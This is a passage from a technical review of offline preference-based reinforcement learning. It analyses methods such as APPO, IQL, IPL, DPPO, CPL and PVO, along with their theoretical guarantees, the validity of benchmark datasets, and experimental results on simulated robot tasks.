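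The limit can also be far larger than necessary. In the coin-toss example of Jiang and Xie, it is about a million after 20 steps. But if each step has its own reward, any $\lambda$ above 4 satisfies the inequality in the proof, because no error in those rewards can distort the target policy's advantage over the logs by more than about four times the penalty. Kang and Oh note that their analysis also works with a coverage ratio based on reward errors, which would capture this difference, but this doesn't help the learner find the ratio.

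They describe trajectory coverage as essential to offline PbRL, citing the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues. But their setting has a reward for each step and logs from a single Markov policy, and Jia and colleagues proved that state-action coverage is enough in that case. The trajectory ratio in Theorem 4.1 therefore seems to come from the proof method, and OPAC, the pessimistic algorithm of Ren and Xie, avoids it.

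### The neural version

For experiments, Kang and Oh replace the exact minimisation in each round with gradient steps on neural networks. They use a discount factor and short segments of trajectories. One network represents $Q$, another a state-value function $V$, and the $Q$ network minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\big[Q(s,\pi)-Q(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1}\Big|\big[\rho(\tau^0)-\rho(\tau^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|,$$

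$$\text{with}\qquad\rho(\tau)=\sum_{l}\big[Q(s_l,a_l)-\gamma V(s_{l+1})\big].$$

In the code, $\lambda$ multiplies the adversarial term, whereas in the theory it multiplies the penalty, so raising it makes the method more pessimistic in the code and less pessimistic in Theorem 4.1. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the adversary from the code but removes the penalty from the theoretical version. The default of 0.03 corresponds roughly to a theoretical value of $1/0.03\approx33$, but the two aren't on the same scale, because the code averages the adversarial term over steps and the theory sums it. Kang and Oh tested 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

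The code also has no transition model. The implied reward depends on the average value of all possible next states, but $\rho$ uses only the next state recorded in the log. This changes nothing in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one it penalises even a correct value function. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability, and ignore the discount. The correct average is 5, so the sampled version makes the implied reward 5 too high or 5 too low. For two segments with one such step each, the errors cancel half the time and add up to 10 otherwise. The penalty is then 5 on average when it should be zero, and the network can reduce it by understating the difference in value between the two next states. This could matter a great deal in medicine, where the same treatment often has different outcomes. Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover this sampled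 version.

Training can also become unstable. The penalty and the adversarial term both grow only in proportion to the adversary's departure from the fit, so wherever the adversarial term is larger, the loss keeps falling as the values diverge. In the three-trajectory example, the assumed range of returns provides a floor, but an ordinary network has none. Cheng and colleagues limited the size of the weights in ATAC's critics and found this crucial for stable learning across values of $\beta$. They also updated the critic at 1,000 times the actor's learning rate, so that it stayed close to the best reply. APPO's procedure, as printed, does not limit the weights. Kang and Oh instead reduced the policy's learning rate to a tenth of the value networks' and slowed the updates of the reference copies that stabilise training.

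With these settings, a training run of 250,000 gradient steps took three to four hours on one consumer graphics card, so APPO is practical to run, as intended. Stability remained a concern, and Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, list unstable training and high variance among the problems of existing algorithms that their next method, PVO, is meant to solve.

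## Methods without an explicit worst case

Most practical methods for offline PbRL use neither an adversary nor a confidence set. They keep the policy close to the logged data indirectly, by training only on logged actions or by adding a penalty for moving away from them. This protects well against unlogged actions. It is less reliable against a case like C in the three-trajectory example, which is in the logs but looked excellent because of two lucky labels.

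### Fitting a reward and labelling the logs

The learner usually fits a reward $\hat r$ to the labels first, then runs offline reinforcement learning on the unlabelled trajectories, using $\hat r$ to assign a reward to every logged step.

In the simplest version, $\hat r(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argued that human judgements often depend on earlier events in a clip and on a few critical moments. They replaced the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted one:

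$$\Pr(\tau^1\succ\tau^0)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^1\,\hat r_t^1-\sum_t w_t^0\,\hat r_t^0\Big).$$

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes both the reward $\hat r_t$ and the weight $w_t$. The reward can depend on every step up to $t$, and the weight on the whole segment. If a robot falls once in a long segment, the model can put most of the weight on the fall.

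The Preference Transformer labels each logged step with a reward computed from a window of recent steps ending at that step. These rewards leave out the weights, so the offline algorithm maximises a plain sum of rewards, although the preference labels only constrained a weighted sum. A policy that sees only the current state also can't respond to the history on which the reward depends. For both reasons, the case for the method is experimental.

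### How implicit Q-learning avoids unlogged actions

The second stage is often implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2022). Ordinary Q-learning estimates an action's value as its reward plus $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the discounted value of the best next action. That maximum includes actions that never appear in the logs. The network can greatly overestimate the values of these actions, the maximum takes the highest estimate, and offline training collects no new data to correct it.

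IQL replaces the maximum with a state-value function $V$, which it fits to logged actions with the expectile loss:

$$\min_V\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[L_\xi\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\Big],\qquad L_\xi(u)=\big|\xi-\mathbf 1\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2.$$

At $\xi=0.5$ the loss is ordinary least squares, and $V(s)$ is the mean value of the logged actions. At $\xi=0.9$ the loss is nine times as large when $V$ lies below an action's value as when it lies above it by the same amount, which pulls $V$ toward the higher logged values. With the fitted returns of A, B and C (0, 0.99 and 3), $V$ is 0.43 at $\xi=0.5$, 0.90 at $\xi=0.9$ and 2.77 at $\xi=0.999$.

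Two more losses complete the algorithm:

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The first averages over next states, so a lucky transition alone doesn't make an action look good. The second trains the policy to copy logged actions, giving more weight to those with high value. A low temperature $\alpha$ makes the weights more unequal. All three losses use $Q$ only at state-action pairs from the logs, so a wildly inaccurate reward estimate for an unlogged action doesn't affect training.

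Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as $\xi$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the best value a policy can achieve using only logged actions. The theorem applies to exact values and a given reward. In practice, the trained policy can still choose an unlogged action. For example, if the logs at some state contain only sharp left and right turns, a policy network that outputs a single bell curve may centre it between the two.

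### The reward errors that remain

In a one-step problem, the exact solution of IQL's policy loss is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \mu(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\alpha}.$$

The running example then gives the following policies, if C is truly worse than A by 1.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | A | B | C | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (copy the logs) | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 32% | 58% | 11% | 0.47 |
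| 1/2 | 8% | 39% | 53% | −0.15 |
| 1/3 | 1% | 9% | 91% | −0.82 |

At $\alpha=1/3$, the setting that Kostrikov and colleagues used for simulated locomotion, the learner picks C about nine times in ten. IQL does not prevent this, because C is a logged action. The factor $\mu(a)$ makes C less likely, but like APPO's penalty, it does not depend on the number of labels. C becomes more likely than B once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.54, whether the estimate of 3 came from two comparisons or two thousand.

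Longer episodes can make errors in the reward model more harmful. IQL can join the start of one logged trajectory to the end of another if they share a state, which lets it outperform every trajectory in the logs. But joining trajectories also tends to favour the logged actions that the reward model overrates most, and no judge has compared the combined trajectory with any other.

Comparing segments of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, because the constant changes both totals by the same amount. This becomes a problem when episodes differ in length. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, adding 1 to every step's reward makes staying upright more attractive, while subtracting 1 can give an early fall the highest total reward.

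### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network from this recipe and keep the rest of IQL. Their method, IPL, learns $Q$ directly from the labels, using the reward that $Q$ implies. Kang and Oh use the same construction in APPO. Write $\tau^+$ for the preferred segment in a pair and $\tau^-$ for the other. With the IQL value function, the loss is

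$$-\mathbb E\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+}r_Q-\sum_{\tau^-}r_Q\Big)+\psi\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[r_Q^2\big],\qquad r_Q=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s').$$

The method still assumes that the judge compares sums of rewards. For a fixed policy, searching over $Q$ is provably at least as good as searching over rewards, but this does not show whether the labels are sufficient to find a good reward.

IPL's conservatism comes from the expectile step and from the squared penalty with weight $\psi$, which pulls rewards towards zero. In the three-trajectory example, $\psi=0.1$ lowers C's return relative to A from 3 to about 1.8, and B's from 0.99 to 0.81. At $\alpha=1/3$ the policy then picks C 28% of the time instead of 91%, and its true average return rises to 0.35. But B never ranks above C, whatever the value of $\psi$. The penalty shrinks the estimates without penalising uncertainty as such. It is averaged over the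 logs, and C makes up only 1% of them, so the penalty on C is about as weak as the evidence from the two labels.

### Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) goes further and trains the policy without any reward or value function. Its method, DPPO, measures the distance $d(\pi,\tau)$ between a policy and a segment. This is the average gap between the logged actions and those that the policy would take in the same states. The loss for a comparison is

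$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(d(\pi,\tau^+)-\rho\,d(\pi,\tau^-)\big)\Big),\qquad 0<\rho\le1.$$

The loss falls when the policy moves towards the preferred segment or away from the other one. The policy step assumes only that a preferred segment contains actions that are better to copy, and needs no assumption about sums of rewards.

The factor $\rho$ supplies the conservatism. Suppose an action is a single number, the preferred segment contains 0.5 and the other contains 0.2. With $\rho=1$, an action of 1.0 has the same loss as 0.5, because it is 0.5 further from both. With $\rho=0.5$, the exponent is $-0.15$ at 0.5 and $+0.1$ at 1.0, so the extreme action loses its appeal. In general, the triangle inequality gives

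$$d(\pi,\tau^+)-\rho\,d(\pi,\tau^-)\ \ge\ (1-\rho)\,d(\pi,\tau^+)-\rho D,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two segments' actions in a shared state. For any $\rho<1$, the minimum for one comparison is therefore exactly the preferred action.

This shows that the policy stays near the logged data, but its return may still be low. If both segments in a pair are poor, the policy copies the better one. DPPO also trains a separate preference model and uses it to label more pairs from the logs, so that model's errors can still affect the policy. The evidence for DPPO is experimental.

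### Contrastive Preference Learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people compare segments by regret, which is how much worse the actions are than the best available ones, rather than by return. If only reaching a goal earns a reward, two segments that stop short of it have equal returns, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it, yet a person would clearly prefer the first.

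The advantage $A^\star(s,a)=Q^\star(s,a)-V^\star(s)$ expresses this for one action, where both values belong to the optimal policy. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the advantages along a segment of $k$ steps telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^k A^\star(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=1}^k r(s_t,a_t)+V^\star(s_{k+1})-V^\star(s_1).$$

A segment therefore gets more credit for ending in a promising state and less for starting in one. For complete episodes from the same start, the two value terms don't affect the comparison, so the regret and return models give the same preferences. The models differ on short segments, which most experiments use. Unlike the return model, the regret model also requires the judge to know how well the best policy would continue from each state.

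The method, CPL, then uses an identity from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for high return and for keeping its choices random. In that framework, the optimal policy satisfies $A^\star(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^\star(a\mid s)$. The policy itself can therefore stand in for the advantage, and the learner needs neither a reward nor a value function. With

$$\ell_\pi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

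the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\ell_\pi(\tau^-)-\ell_\pi(\tau^+)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This is ordinary supervised learning. Hejna and colleagues report that CPL ran 1.6 times as fast as the reinforcement learning alternative with a quarter of the parameters. CPL also removes the undetermined constant, because probabilities must add up to 1 in every state.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* proves that its algorithm, CPL, recovers the optimal policy from an unlimited number of comparisons if the judges follow the regret model. It also proves that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function, however few labels there are. The second result offers little safety, because that reward function may not resemble the true one.

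*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) notes that with finite data, many policies can minimise its loss, including some that strongly favour unlogged actions. In the running example with $\alpha=1$, CPL predicts that B beats A with probability $\pi(B)/(\pi(A)+\pi(B))$, so the labels determine only the odds between trajectories. If a fourth trajectory D never appears in the logs, a policy can give it 99% of the probability without changing the loss, provided the odds among A, B and C stay the same. Even without D, unregularised CPL ends up always picking C, like the greedy learner.

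CPL's conservative version multiplies $\ell_\pi(\tau^-)$ by DPPO's factor $\rho<1$. Moving probability to D lowers both log-probabilities by some amount $x$, which now raises the exponent by $(1-\rho)x$. Putting any probability on an unlogged trajectory therefore increases the loss.

The factor also helps with C. With $\rho=0.5$, the best policy in the example picks B about 71% of the time, A 22% and C 7%, for a true average return of 0.64. C gets little probability because giving it more would improve the objective on only two comparisons and worsen it on a hundred. More wins would raise C's probability, so this penalty, unlike the one in IQL, depends on the number of labels. However, $\rho<1$ distorts the odds even with unlimited data, so the recovery theorem no longer applies.

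### Representations first, preferences later

*Beyond Reward* (2023) also drops the separate reward model, because of the risk of overoptimisation. Its method, OPPO, learns both a vector that represents preferred behaviour and a policy that takes this vector as input. Yang and colleagues also steer a policy with a vector, but they do most of the learning before using any labels.

From the unlabelled logs, the learner estimates the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair, starting from a given one. Multiplying the visits by rewards and adding up gives the action-value function. Yang and colleagues use an existing method that approximates the successor measure by a product of two networks, $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$, where the vector $z$ specifies the task. For a reward $r$,

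$$z_r=\mathbb E_\mu\big[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big],\qquad Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r.$$

After this pretraining, the labels only have to determine $z$, which has a few hundred entries. Let $z_\tau$ be the average of $B$ over the steps of a segment. The learner minimises

$$-\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{e^{z^\top z_{\tau^+}}}{e^{z^\top z_{\tau^+}}+e^{z^\top z_{\tau^-}}}\Big],$$

which pulls $z$ towards preferred segments and away from the others. With the networks frozen, this is a convex problem. A second version also fine-tunes the networks as $z$ changes.

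The derivation starts from a Bradley–Terry reward that is linear in $B$, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as avoiding an explicit reward model. If the features in $B$ are uncorrelated and equally scaled over the logs, $z$ is that reward's weight vector. The main change is that the features come from unlabelled data, which leaves far fewer parameters to estimate from the scarce labels.

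The tests covered 16 simulated control tasks. Each environment had 5 million logged steps from an exploration algorithm, and a program compared 2,000 pairs of segments for each task using the true rewards. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

| Domain | Best earlier offline PbRL method | Search for $z$ only | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
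| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The 424 is the mean of the four task scores. The paper reports an average of 345, which doesn't match them.) The method needed few labels. In a separate Quadruped test with shorter segments, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. With human labels on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the method scored 89 to DPPO's 75 on one dataset and 70 to DPPO's 76 on another.

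Much of the gain seems to come from pretraining. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, the scores were 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. These scores account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement over earlier methods on Cheetah and Walker, and about 40% on Quadruped.

The method has no explicit pessimism. Unlike IQL, it evaluates $F$ at the actions that the current policy would choose, even if those actions are not in the logs, so it depends on logs that cover the environment broadly. In the maze, it averaged 6 when the goal was in the bottom right room, while the best earlier method reached 78. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to sparse coverage of parts of the maze and to uninformative labels.

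They sketch a proof of an error bound for the search with frozen networks. The bound requires the pretrained policies to be nearly optimal for every reward, and it grows as the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ shrinks. That eigenvalue measures how much the compared segments vary in the direction where they vary least. The labels must therefore cover every direction, whereas the pessimistic bound of Zhu and colleagues requires them to cover only the direction of the target policy. The result doesn't extend to fine-tuning, which produced the best scores.

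### Synthetic failures

*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive training to logs in which rewards are rare. The method avoids value functions because value estimates from such logs tend to be too optimistic about poorly represented actions. It uses successful demonstrations in place of preferred segments and trains the policy to distinguish them from failures in the logs and from synthetic behaviours generated outside the range of the data.

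The synthetic behaviours address the problem with CPL that D illustrated. If a comparison ranks B above D, giving D 99% of the probability now increases the loss. When a successful action is compared with every alternative available in a state, the contrastive loss can approach zero only if the policy gives that action nearly all of its probability.

Qiu and colleagues report that their method learned faster and reached substantially better final performance than existing methods on difficult sparse-reward benchmarks. Those experiments support the synthetic comparisons as a useful default, but nobody has observed the outcomes that the comparisons assume. If D is actually better than anything in the logs, the invented label is wrong, and the policy learns to avoid D as firmly as it would a real failure. Where outcomes are random, a poor action can also succeed once by luck, and the method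 then treats it as an example to copy.

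## What the control experiments show

Experiments on simulated robots show that a few hundred comparisons can be enough to learn useful behaviour from logs. They provide much less evidence about pessimism. On many standard datasets, a learner that stays close to the logs does well whatever the labels are. On datasets that avoid this problem, APPO does about as well overall as a plain baseline, and a later method without an adversary does better than both.

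### Good policies from uninformative rewards

A dataset can show how well a method learns from preferences only if a learner with a bad reward model scores poorly on it. Shin and colleagues checked whether this holds for 17 D4RL datasets. They replaced every logged reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and then ran offline reinforcement learning as usual. Either change removes all information about the task from the rewards. The reported scores are for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies logged actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value, as the last step of IQL does. Each score is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

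| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss without the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality logs | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah, mixed-quality logs | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 4.6% |
| Half-cheetah, random logs | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

The loss is the true-reward score minus the best of the other three scores, divided by the true-reward score minus the worst of those three. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant reward worked slightly better than the true one.

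Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a loss of about 20% or more, which left five of the 17. Two of these barely qualify. The half-cheetah dataset with random logs is exactly at the threshold, and a kitchen task has a printed score of 0.3 with both true and zero rewards.

When all rewards are zero, AWR gives every logged action the same weight and becomes plain imitation, which is enough if the logs come from an expert. But AWR made poor use of the true rewards, scoring 572 on the hopper's expert logs, about half its score on the medium-quality ones. A stronger algorithm might have gained more from the true rewards, so some of the rejected datasets could still be useful tests.

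Another valid test is to set opposite tasks on the same logs. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes in which random actions moved a cart and its attached pole along a track. They used these logs to train one policy to swing the pole clockwise and another to swing it anticlockwise. In the logs, the pole turned each way for about 72 of the 200 steps in an episode. The trained policies turned it the preferred way for 128 and 190 steps. No bias in the logs could have helped with both tasks, so the preferences must have caused the increases.

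### Survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that even a reward with the wrong sign can produce a good policy. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including ATAC and IQL, using 10 seeds per setting. For each dataset they tried the true rewards, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards multiplied by −1.

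The hopper earns reward for moving forward, and its episode ends if it falls. ATAC trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour policy, and in some cases better than ATAC trained on the true rewards. This happened even with negated rewards, which penalise forward movement.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything outside the logs. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transition of each fall, so a falling robot leaves the logged data. The algorithm therefore learns to stay upright as long as possible. In the hopper logs, the robots that stayed up longest were mostly the ones that hopped forward well, so a policy that imitates long survival also scores well on the true task. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the logs a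 survival instinct.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given any reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi;\tilde r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\}\Big]=0.$$

The constraint prevents the policy from reaching any state-action pair that isn't in the logs. If every policy that meets the constraint happens to perform well on the real task, the choice of $\tilde r$ hardly matters.

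The effect disappears when the logs contain many ways to survive. In half-cheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, and wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did worse than true ones on hopper logs collected from many policies. Shin and colleagues had found no drop in performance on similar logs with AWR, so a dataset's validity can depend on the algorithm as well as the data.

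To measure a dataset's bias, Li and colleagues propose

$$\frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\{\hat J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}},$$

where $\hat J^\star$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other three terms are the true returns of policies trained on the wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of those policies earns 80, the bias is 5. If it earns 20, the bias is 1.25. On the expert logs of the hopper and of a two-legged walker, the measured bias was infinite.

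This is a particular problem for research on pessimistic PbRL. A pessimistic method could outperform others on a biased dataset because it stays within the logged data, even if its reward model is useless. Li and colleagues prove that several algorithms have a survival instinct, including ATAC and CPPO, the forerunners of APPO and FREEHAND.

### Logs that require a reward

APPO's main test uses datasets that Choi, Jung and colleagues released in 2024 with their paper *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The tasks come from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm jobs such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Kang and Oh chose these datasets because a learner trained on them can't solve the tasks with random or constant rewards.

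Using Meta-World doesn't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues also used it, but their data for each task contained 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of that controller. On most of those tasks, ATAC trained with wrong rewards matched or beat imitation.

Choi and colleagues instead used the replay buffers of agents that were still learning online and that succeeded about half the time. A replay buffer stores what an agent did during training, including its early failures. Li and colleagues' explanation suggests that this makes the test valid, because when logs contain so much bad behaviour, staying within them is no longer enough to do the task. But using agents that are still learning also puts the test outside APPO's guarantee, because their policies keep changing and the guarantee assumes that all the logs come from a single policy.

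### APPO against the plain baseline

Kang and Oh drew random pairs of 25-step segments and used a program to label them. If the true returns of the two segments differed by more than 12.5, the program marked the one with the higher return as better; otherwise it recorded a tie. Each method received 500 or 1,000 labels and was trained with five seeds. The score is the percentage of episodes in which the arm completed the task.

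The plain baseline fits a reward to each state and action and then runs IQL. It uses the same reward model as APPO, so differences between the two come from how they train the policy. Kang and Oh ran both methods themselves but copied Choi and colleagues' scores for the Preference Transformer, DPPO, IPL, and IQL with the true reward.

| Task, with 500 labels | IQL with true reward | Plain baseline | APPO |
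|---|---|---|---|
| Button press from above | 88.3 | 10.1 | 53.5 |
| Button press from above, with a wall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 64.3 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 98.0 | 87.7 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
| Sweep into | 78.8 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.0 | 26.8 |

The largest gaps are too large to be due to chance. APPO leads by 43 points on the button press and trails by 60 on the sweep, and the standard deviation across seeds on those two tasks is at most 14 points for either method.

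APPO and the plain baseline perform similarly overall. Across the eight tasks and two label counts, each wins eight of the 16 comparisons. APPO's average rank among the five preference methods is 2.125, against 2.316 for the baseline, a difference of about three places in total over the 16 comparisons. Kang and Oh describe APPO's performance as comparable to the state of the art, and the table supports that description.

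### Policies that beat the true reward

On the dial task and the button task with a wall, APPO scored higher than IQL did with the true reward. The two runs differ in algorithm as well as reward, so this doesn't show that a reward estimated from 500 comparisons is more useful than the true one. APPO might have scored higher still with the true reward, but Kang and Oh's results don't include that run.

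The score also differs from what the policies maximise. Success in these tasks means completing the task, while the true return is the total reward collected along the way. A policy can collect a lot of reward near the goal without finishing, so a higher success rate doesn't imply a higher true return.

Chance may account for part of the result too. On the button with a wall, APPO leads IQL with the true reward by 8 points, but APPO's standard deviation is 21 points, so its average over five seeds has a standard error of about 9. On the dial, the lead is smaller but the runs are more consistent, and APPO kept that lead with 1,000 labels.

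### Changing λ, the labels and the logs

The experiment that bears most directly on pessimism varies $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the adversary in APPO's code. Kang and Oh report that APPO learned successfully over a wide range of values, and that tuning $\lambda$ improved its performance and stability. They show these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. As with ATAC's $\beta$, they judged each setting by running the policy in the simulator.

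In another experiment, the number of labels ranged from 100 to 2,000. APPO's results varied about as much as the baseline's, and with 100 labels it already beat IQL trained with the true reward. When the number of labels was fixed at 1,000 and the amount of unlabelled data varied, APPO's success rate changed gradually, while the baseline's fluctuated.

A few hundred labels can cover a lot of a small dataset. Five hundred pairs of 25-step segments contain up to 25,000 steps, which is a quarter of the 100,000 steps Kang and Oh list for the button-press logs. This coverage may help to explain why so few labels suffice. It also makes the test less like the case of trajectory C, where almost nobody had compared the behaviour that looked best.

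### PVO and a stronger baseline

Kang and Oh tested PVO a year later on the same tasks. PVO is IQL with one loss changed. IQL fits its action values to the learned reward of each step, whereas PVO fits them to the difference in learned reward between two whole segments. PVO has no adversary, and its guarantee holds only if the data covers every policy it might return.

The new tests added two sets of logs, medium-expert and DMControl. Kang and Oh generated the medium-expert logs themselves, mixing expert episodes with random ones and with expert episodes from other tasks. DMControl is a collection of simulated bodies that have to walk or run. The table averages the results for 500 and 1,000 labels.

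| Logs | Plain baseline | APPO | PVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, replay buffers (success, %) | 56.3 | 55.0 | 67.6 |
| Meta-World, medium-expert (success, %) | 62.8 | 24.2 | 70.5 |
| DMControl, replay buffers (return) | 484 | 337 | 509 |

PVO's lead is clearest on the replay buffers, where it beats the baseline in 14 of 16 comparisons. On the medium-expert logs, it wins six, ties one and loses nine. Its average there is still higher, but nearly nine-tenths of the total margin comes from the dial task. On DMControl, PVO wins on the running cheetah, loses on the walker and is about level on the four-legged robot. Only the replay-buffer results support Kang and Oh's claim that PVO "consistently outperforms" the baselines.

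They also emphasise PVO's stability. On the replay buffers, its lowest score on any task is 28%, against 14% for the baseline and 17% for APPO, so it is less likely to fail completely on a new task. However, its scores vary more across seeds than the baseline's, though less than APPO's. The average standard deviation is 9.4 points for PVO, 8.4 for the baseline and 11.0 for APPO.

The plain baseline's average on the replay buffers rose from 50.0% in the APPO experiments to 56.3% in the PVO experiments. Kang and Oh had tried two values for how strongly IQL favours high-value actions and settled on 10 instead of 3. The 6.3-point increase is larger than APPO's original 5-point lead over the baseline.

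The data may have changed as well. The PVO paper lists the replay buffers at exactly three times the sizes in the APPO paper, yet APPO's scores are the same in both papers. Either one paper's list is wrong, or PVO and the new baseline trained on three times as much data as APPO.

The medium-expert results are even less consistent. With 1,000 labels on the sweep-into task, the baseline succeeded 8.5% of the time in the first paper and 95.0% in the second. APPO's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.0%, so the ranking reversed. Both papers describe the same mixture of episodes, but the second lists more data. Such a large difference between two experiments by the same researchers is a good reason to distrust small differences between methods.

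### Which part of the method helps

To isolate the effect of PVO's loss, Kang and Oh put it into two other offline algorithms, TD3+BC and XQL, and compared each with its original version. Both improved substantially on the eight replay-buffer tasks with 1,000 labels. PVO itself is IQL with the same change, which raises the average from 58.8% to 69.1%.

Kang and Oh hypothesize that the usual step-by-step loss passes an error in one reward back through the values of all earlier steps, while the segment loss spreads errors out. The comparison of success rates doesn't test this hypothesis.

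Comparing segments, rather than using an adversary, could account for most of APPO's gain on the button press task. APPO's penalty compares pairs of segments in much the same way as PVO's loss. With 500 labels, PVO reaches 56.8% without an adversary and APPO reaches 53.5% with one, while the improved baseline reaches only 18.9%. The button with a wall is better evidence for the adversary, since APPO scores 64.3% there and PVO 39.4%, although both results vary widely across seeds.

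APPO may have done poorly on the medium-expert logs because it was too pessimistic. Only one in twelve episodes in those logs comes from an expert performing the right task. In the three-trajectory example, a rarer trajectory needed a weaker adversary, or APPO would push its value to the minimum. Kang and Oh kept APPO's earlier setting of $\lambda$ for the new logs but retuned the baseline. APPO might have done much better with a weaker adversary, but they didn't report that test.

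Like APPO, PVO takes the shortcut of using the logged next state instead of a transition model. When Kang and Oh added a learned transition model to PVO, its average success rate changed by about two points at most and did not consistently rise or fall. But the simulators' physics is essentially deterministic, so the test could not reveal the errors this shortcut causes when outcomes are random.

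### Pessimism without noisy judges

A direct test of pessimism would keep the reward model fixed, vary only the strength of the pessimism, and compare each policy's return under the learned reward with its true return. APPO's $\lambda$ experiment comes closest, but Kang and Oh score policies only by task success or true return, so a low score could mean either that the policy exploited an error in the reward model or that training went badly.

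The synthetic labels also remove one of the main sources of such errors, the mistaken judgements that made trajectory C look excellent, because a program that compares true returns never prefers the worse segment. The reward model can still be wrong about behaviour that no comparison covers.

The experiments also cannot confirm the theoretical guarantees. APPO's reward model gives each step a reward between −1 and 1, so two 25-step segments can differ by up to 50. At that range, the constant $\kappa$ in the guarantee is about $5\times10^{21}$. This makes the bound too loose to be useful for 500 labels, and the methods work far better than the worst-case theory can explain.

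### A small test with people

In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each labelled 100 randomly chosen pairs of segments for a task in the medium-sized maze, one of the datasets on which uninformative rewards fail. The best version of their method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 44.8 for a random policy, so the human labels recovered about 87% of the possible improvement. All six participants also taught the anticlockwise circuits from the earlier maze experiment.

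This is better evidence that the labels carried real information than a high score on the hopper would be. It isn't evidence that pessimism helps, because Shin and colleagues didn't vary how cautious the learner was. The judgements were also easy, since anyone can see whether a dot is moving towards a goal. In the harder pen-turning task that Yang and colleagues tested with human labels, whether their method beat DPPO depended on the dataset.

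When Shin and colleagues pooled the labels from all six people, the policy trained on them did better than most policies trained on a single person's labels. They suggest that the larger pool gave their algorithm more informative pairs to choose from.

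## Which pairs are labelled, and what wrong labels do

A learner that can't act in the environment may still choose which pairs a person compares, and choosing well can reduce the number of labels it needs severalfold. Wrong labels are a separate problem. Pessimism protects against having too few labels, but if the labels are biased, collecting more only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

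### Asking where reward models disagree

Shin and colleagues start with a few randomly chosen labelled pairs and train several reward networks that differ only in their random starting weights. For each candidate pair of logged segments, let $p$ be the fraction of networks that predict a win for the first segment. The disagreement score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the networks split evenly. A person labels the highest-scoring pair, the networks are retrained, and the process repeats.

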